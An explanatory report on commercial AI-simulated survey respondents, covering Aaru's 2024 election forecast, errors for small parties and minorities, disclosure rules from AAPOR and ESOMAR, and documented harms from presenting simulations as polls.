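A brief search found no comparison of countries using the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6, Claude Fable and Gemini 4. The closest is a European test of Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026). Imam, whose company sells such simulations, also trained an open model on more than 12 million published results for groups such as age bands and regions. On opinion surveys from the same series as its training data, this model misplaced around 6% of answers, about the same as the two Claude models. On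 new questions, it misplaced 4.7%, compared with 3.7% for Opus 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, so a strong general model can do better than a specialised one on unfamiliar questions.

The test can't show whether the national gap has narrowed, because the prompt gave each model the national result and asked only how a group differed from it.

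## Commercial use of simulated respondents and the effects of uneven error

Companies sell simulated respondents for political and policy questions, although most of their clients seem to be businesses testing products and advertising. Nearly all the documented political cases are American. Sellers have published little evidence that their methods work for the populations their clients ask about, and a good result on American votes is only weak evidence that they do.

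### Sellers, clients and published tests

Heartland Forward's *Topline Results Maternal Health Poll* (2026) put support for paid maternity leave from employers at 79.2%, but no Americans were interviewed for it. The think tank, which the Walton family of Walmart created and funds, hired Aaru, a start-up that builds simulated people from demographic and behavioural data. The results page describes Aaru's data as "exceptionally accurate". In a press release, Heartland Forward described the method as "surveying general-population adults", with oversamples in nine Southern states. In a real survey, oversampling means interviewing more people from a small group to make the estimate for that group more precise, whereas adding simulated people only repeats the assumptions about the group already in the model.

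FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) describes how the news site Axios then reported the results much like those of any other survey. According to Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls*, Axios wrote about what "people" think without mentioning that they were language models. Around the same time, the Public Sentiment Institute, a small American pollster, added 114 simulated respondents to a sample of 373 real ones. Heartland Forward had also hired Aaru in 2024 for a nine-state poll on attitudes to AI, and according to Yield PRO's *No people, no problem*, news coverage glossed over the method then too.

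Larger companies are entering the market. The survey firm Qualtrics now lets clients combine simulated and human panels, and a start-up called Simile raised $100 million in February 2026. Gallup has a partnership with Simile, according to Awesome Capital's *No real people were polled* (2026), a blog post summarising a New York Times article. By contrast, Pew Research Center does not simulate public opinion, as its head of methods explained in *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). In *What is "Synthetic Sample"?*, the research firm Verian rejects simulated samples for public-sector and policy work, partly because they can miss changing opinion on fast-moving issues.

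There is less evidence of political use outside the United States. The British company Electric Twin sells simulated audiences, and Imam's company offers simulations of European populations. ESOMAR, a global association of market researchers, asked its members about AI in October 2025 and got 64 replies. Its report, *AI Trends And Insights* (2026), describes simulated personas as still a niche. Use may be more common than it looks, because most of Aaru's clients kept quiet about it in 2024, and a Democratic pollster told Silver Bulletin that any campaign using the method was keeping it "incredibly quiet".

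Commercial vendors seldom let outsiders test their products, so most evaluations use simulated respondents that the evaluators built themselves, according to Naxion's *The Evolutionary Advance of Synthetic Respondents* (2026). Ben Warner, a co-founder of Electric Twin, argues that academics' failures are therefore weak evidence about a system with far more money and work behind it. His company averages predictions from several models and prompts, and he showed Silver Bulletin a comparison in which its system beat a published academic method. His objection is fair, but buyers cannot assess the company's claim to do better until outsiders can repeat such comparisons.

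### Aaru's forecast of the 2024 American election

Aaru, unusually, agreed to a public test before the 2024 US presidential election. It simulated at least a thousand voters in each important state, gave them the news such people might read up to the last weekend, and asked how they would vote. *An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election* (Chua, 2024) reported the resulting odds the day before the vote. The table converts them all into Donald Trump's chance of winning.

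| State | Trump's chance, according to Aaru |
|---|---|
| Arizona | 73.3% |
| North Carolina | 62.1% |
| Georgia | 61.8% |
| Wisconsin | 49.1% |
| Pennsylvania | 47.6% |
| Nevada | 46.6% |
| Michigan | 36.7% |

Trump won all seven swing states, but Aaru favoured Kamala Harris in four of them and predicted that she would narrowly win the presidency. Aaru also forecast three Senate races. It was right about Montana and Nebraska but gave Sherrod Brown a 54.2% chance of winning in Ohio, where he lost.

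Aaru co-founder Cameron Fink replied that "53-47 is not significantly different from 48-52" and that Aaru was within the margin of error, according to Semafor's *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election* (2024). He also said the method was faster and cheaper than traditional polling, "and still more accurate".

Part of this defence is reasonable. A forecaster who gives a candidate a 49% chance has not made a bad mistake if that candidate wins. The Brier score takes this into account by averaging the squared gap between each stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Aaru's seven state forecasts score about 0.23, which is only slightly better than always saying 50%, but not disastrous. On November 2, Silver Bulletin's own forecast, which uses real polls, gave Harris a 48.2%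 chance, close to Aaru's 50.5%.

But the appeal to a margin of error is wrong. A margin of error describes how far a random sample of people may differ from the population by chance. Aaru could have made it as small as it liked by simulating more voters, without getting any closer to the truth. The claim of greater accuracy also has little support. The Express Tribune's *Young US entrepreneurs use AI chatbots to predict elections* (2024) reported that Aaru had correctly predicted the winner of one Democratic primary in New York that summer, but a single race is little evidence. A later report by Aaru and the consultancy EY gives two cases in which a simulation came closer to the real figure than a survey did, but neither was a prediction made in advance. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* found that simulated data missed the margin by more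 than polling averages did (8.3 points against 6.4), though Verasight sells human surveys.

Even a perfect American forecast would have told a client in Germany or Sweden very little.

### An American test and a six-party election

A hypothetical company assigns each simulated person's vote to the party the person leans towards or, if there is none, to the largest party on the person's side of the political centre. It tests this method on 1,000 American voters. Of these, 900 lean towards one of the two main parties, and 95% of those 900 vote for it, so the method gets 855 of their votes right. It also gets half of the other 100 right. The company can now truthfully advertise that its method matches the votes of nine in ten voters. In this example, the errors in the two directions also cancel, so the simulated result is almost exactly right.

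The company then sells the method in a country with six parties, where a party needs 5% of the vote to enter parliament. Of 1,000 voters there, 80 choose the Liberals, but only 30 of them lean towards the party. The other 50 either lean towards the Conservatives or are right of centre and lean towards no party, and the method counts them all as Conservative voters. It also counts as Liberal voters 5 people who lean towards the Liberals but vote Conservative. This example generously assumes that all other errors cancel.

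| | Real result | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 30.0% | 34.5% |
| Social Democrats | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Greens | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Far right | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Left | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Liberals | 8.0% | 3.5% |

The average error is only 1.5 points per party, which would look good even in a test on local voters. But the simulation cuts the Liberals' support by more than half and puts them out of parliament. A donor who relied on it might give up on them, and the Conservatives might start looking for another coalition partner. The American test could not have revealed this problem, because almost everyone there votes for the party they lean towards.

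The numbers are invented but plausible. Fewer than four in ten FDP voters in the 2017 German survey leaned towards the party, and when Holtdirk and colleagues simulated the same survey with GPT-4o, the model gave the FDP only about a third of its real share. Simulations can also get turnout wrong, and GPT-4-Turbo greatly overestimated it across Europe in 2024.

The same thing can happen to a small group within a country. The error in a national total is the sum, over all groups, of

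group's share of the population × error within the group

Suppose a minority makes up 3% of the population and 30% of its members support a policy, but a simulation estimates their support at 70%. If the simulation is exactly right about everyone else, its national figure is off by 0.03 × 40 = 1.2 points, which is less than the sampling error of an ordinary poll. But a government that reads the breakdown by group will wrongly believe that most of the minority supports the policy.

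### Cost, speed and people who are hard to reach

Simulated surveys cost far less than surveys of real people and can be ready the same day. *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* (Tewari, 2026) reports that one provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people. Chua argues that Aaru therefore only needs to be as good as the polls, and adds that simulated people "will always pick the phone". Clients can also ask simulated people for their reasons. One simulated woman in Colorado said she had switched from Trump to Harris over online privacy. Her explanation may give a campaign an idea to test, but it is not evidence that any real voter switched for that reason.

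Pre-testing is probably the most defensible use. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), describes running a questionnaire past simulated respondents to find ambiguous wording or questions that the program skips by mistake. People then answer the corrected questionnaire, so an error in the simulation does less damage. Warner similarly compares polls and simulations to different tools. He would not expect his system to work better than asking people how they will vote, but thinks it could help to model turnout.

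Supporters also hope to learn about people who rarely answer surveys. In a talk on their European study, von der Heyde and colleagues listed this among the reasons for trying simulation, along with sensitive topics and respondents who tire of long interviews. But a group missing from surveys may also be missing from the text and data behind the model. Rothschild and colleagues think models probably simulate a population less accurately the more expensive it is to reach.

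That is a judgement, but some evidence points the same way. Pew tested "digital twins", simulated versions of survey respondents, and found them especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults (Smith, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, 2026). The simulated answers also exaggerated differences between groups and made some opinions look almost universal (Smith, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, 2026). In Verasight's first test, the errors were larger for smaller groups (FlowingData, *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling*, 2025), partly because there were few real people to compare with.

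Checking a simulation's accuracy for a small group requires interviewing real people, which uses up much of the money the simulation saves. In the example of the 3% minority, an ordinary sample of 1,000 contains about 30 members of the group, so the margin of error on their real support is about 16 points. Reducing it to 5 points takes roughly 320 interviews with members of the group. A researcher who has done those interviews already has the answer to that question, and the simulation's accuracy on one question is a poor guide to its accuracy on the next.

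Rothschild and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that researchers interview some people and use their answers to correct the simulated ones. This could reduce the number of interviews needed when the simulation is reasonably good for a group, but researchers must still reach some of its members, and the method works only if those people are typical of the rest. Nate Silver argues in a comment for Silver Bulletin that a model might estimate the views of young Black men who voted for Trump from past data, but if their opinions shift, only new interviews will reveal it.

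### Rules on disclosure and validation

AAPOR's members changed their rules in June 2026. Under AAPOR's *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), simulated respondents are not "participants", and researchers should not use "poll" or "survey" for data created by AI. Heartland Forward's release came out three months earlier, but it would break this rule today. When researchers publish results or hand them to a client, they must also

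- say whether the sample was AI-generated or mixed, and make clear to readers if not all participants were human,
- describe how they generated the responses,
- give the number of human responses, and
- say whether and how people checked the AI's output.

Several of these duties are new, including explaining how researchers created artificial samples, according to AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026). AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), the list for its Transparency Initiative, contains the same requirements. The task force recommends against reporting the number of simulated respondents, because a large number does not indicate quality.

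ESOMAR and the International Chamber of Commerce also revised their joint code, which more than 60 associations in over 50 countries recognise. The revised code requires researchers to tell clients about any simulated data or personas and how much human oversight there was (ICC/ESOMAR, 2025). Published findings need a similar disclosure if simulated data played a significant role. Researchers must also design their work for "the population in question" and be open about where the data fail to represent it well. ESOMAR has also published lists of questions for buyers to ask vendors (Research World, *World Standards Day 2025*, 2025).

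The World Association for Public Opinion Research (WAPOR) and ESOMAR jointly issue a guideline on opinion polls, listed in ESOMAR's *Codes and Guidelines*, but WAPOR does not seem to have a separate rule on simulated respondents. It hosted the talk by von der Heyde and colleagues, who concluded that language models can at most supplement survey data, but their conclusion is not WAPOR policy.

The advice on validating simulations for each population is stricter than the rules. Rothschild and colleagues call it crucial to check predictions against separate answers from people in the target population, and warn that good performance may not carry over to another language or group, or even to the same task later. But they deliberately prescribe no method, and AAPOR's code requires researchers only to disclose what validation took place or to say that they don't know. The company in the six-party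 example could comply with the code by saying it had validated its method on American voters. A newspaper reader probably wouldn't notice the problem with this, though a careful client would.

### Documented and feared harm

The clearest documented harm so far is mislabelling. The Axios story presented a model's predictions as the views of Americans. Nobody seems to have asked real people the same questions at the time, so we don't know whether the figures were also wrong. There also seems to be no documented case of a government or party making a bad decision because a simulation misjudged a group. But this is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because clients rarely say that they use simulations.

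On October 20, during the 2026 midterm campaign, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had invented most of its data. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that major poll aggregators had used the firm's numbers and that one later removed 17 Wedgewood polls. The false figures also appeared in AI platforms' answers about 15 races. *'It killed us'* (Shmilovitz, 2026) reports that a Senate candidate in Michigan said the figures drove away donors and contributed to her withdrawal. Nobody has established that Wedgewood used language models, so this is not a case of harm from simulated respondents, but a simulation published as a poll could spread in the same way.

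Other harms are still only feared. The European Survey Research Association (ESRA 2026) warns that bots that simulate human opinions could threaten democratic processes, because surveys influence both the public and politicians. Morris, who wrote Verasight's tests, also runs the poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne, which fears a feedback loop in which models learn from polls that already contain simulated answers. FiftyPlusOne excludes all such polls from its averages, including those that mix real and simulated people. Averaging helps when pollsters make different mistakes, but simulations that rely on similar models and data are likely to be wrong in the same direction.
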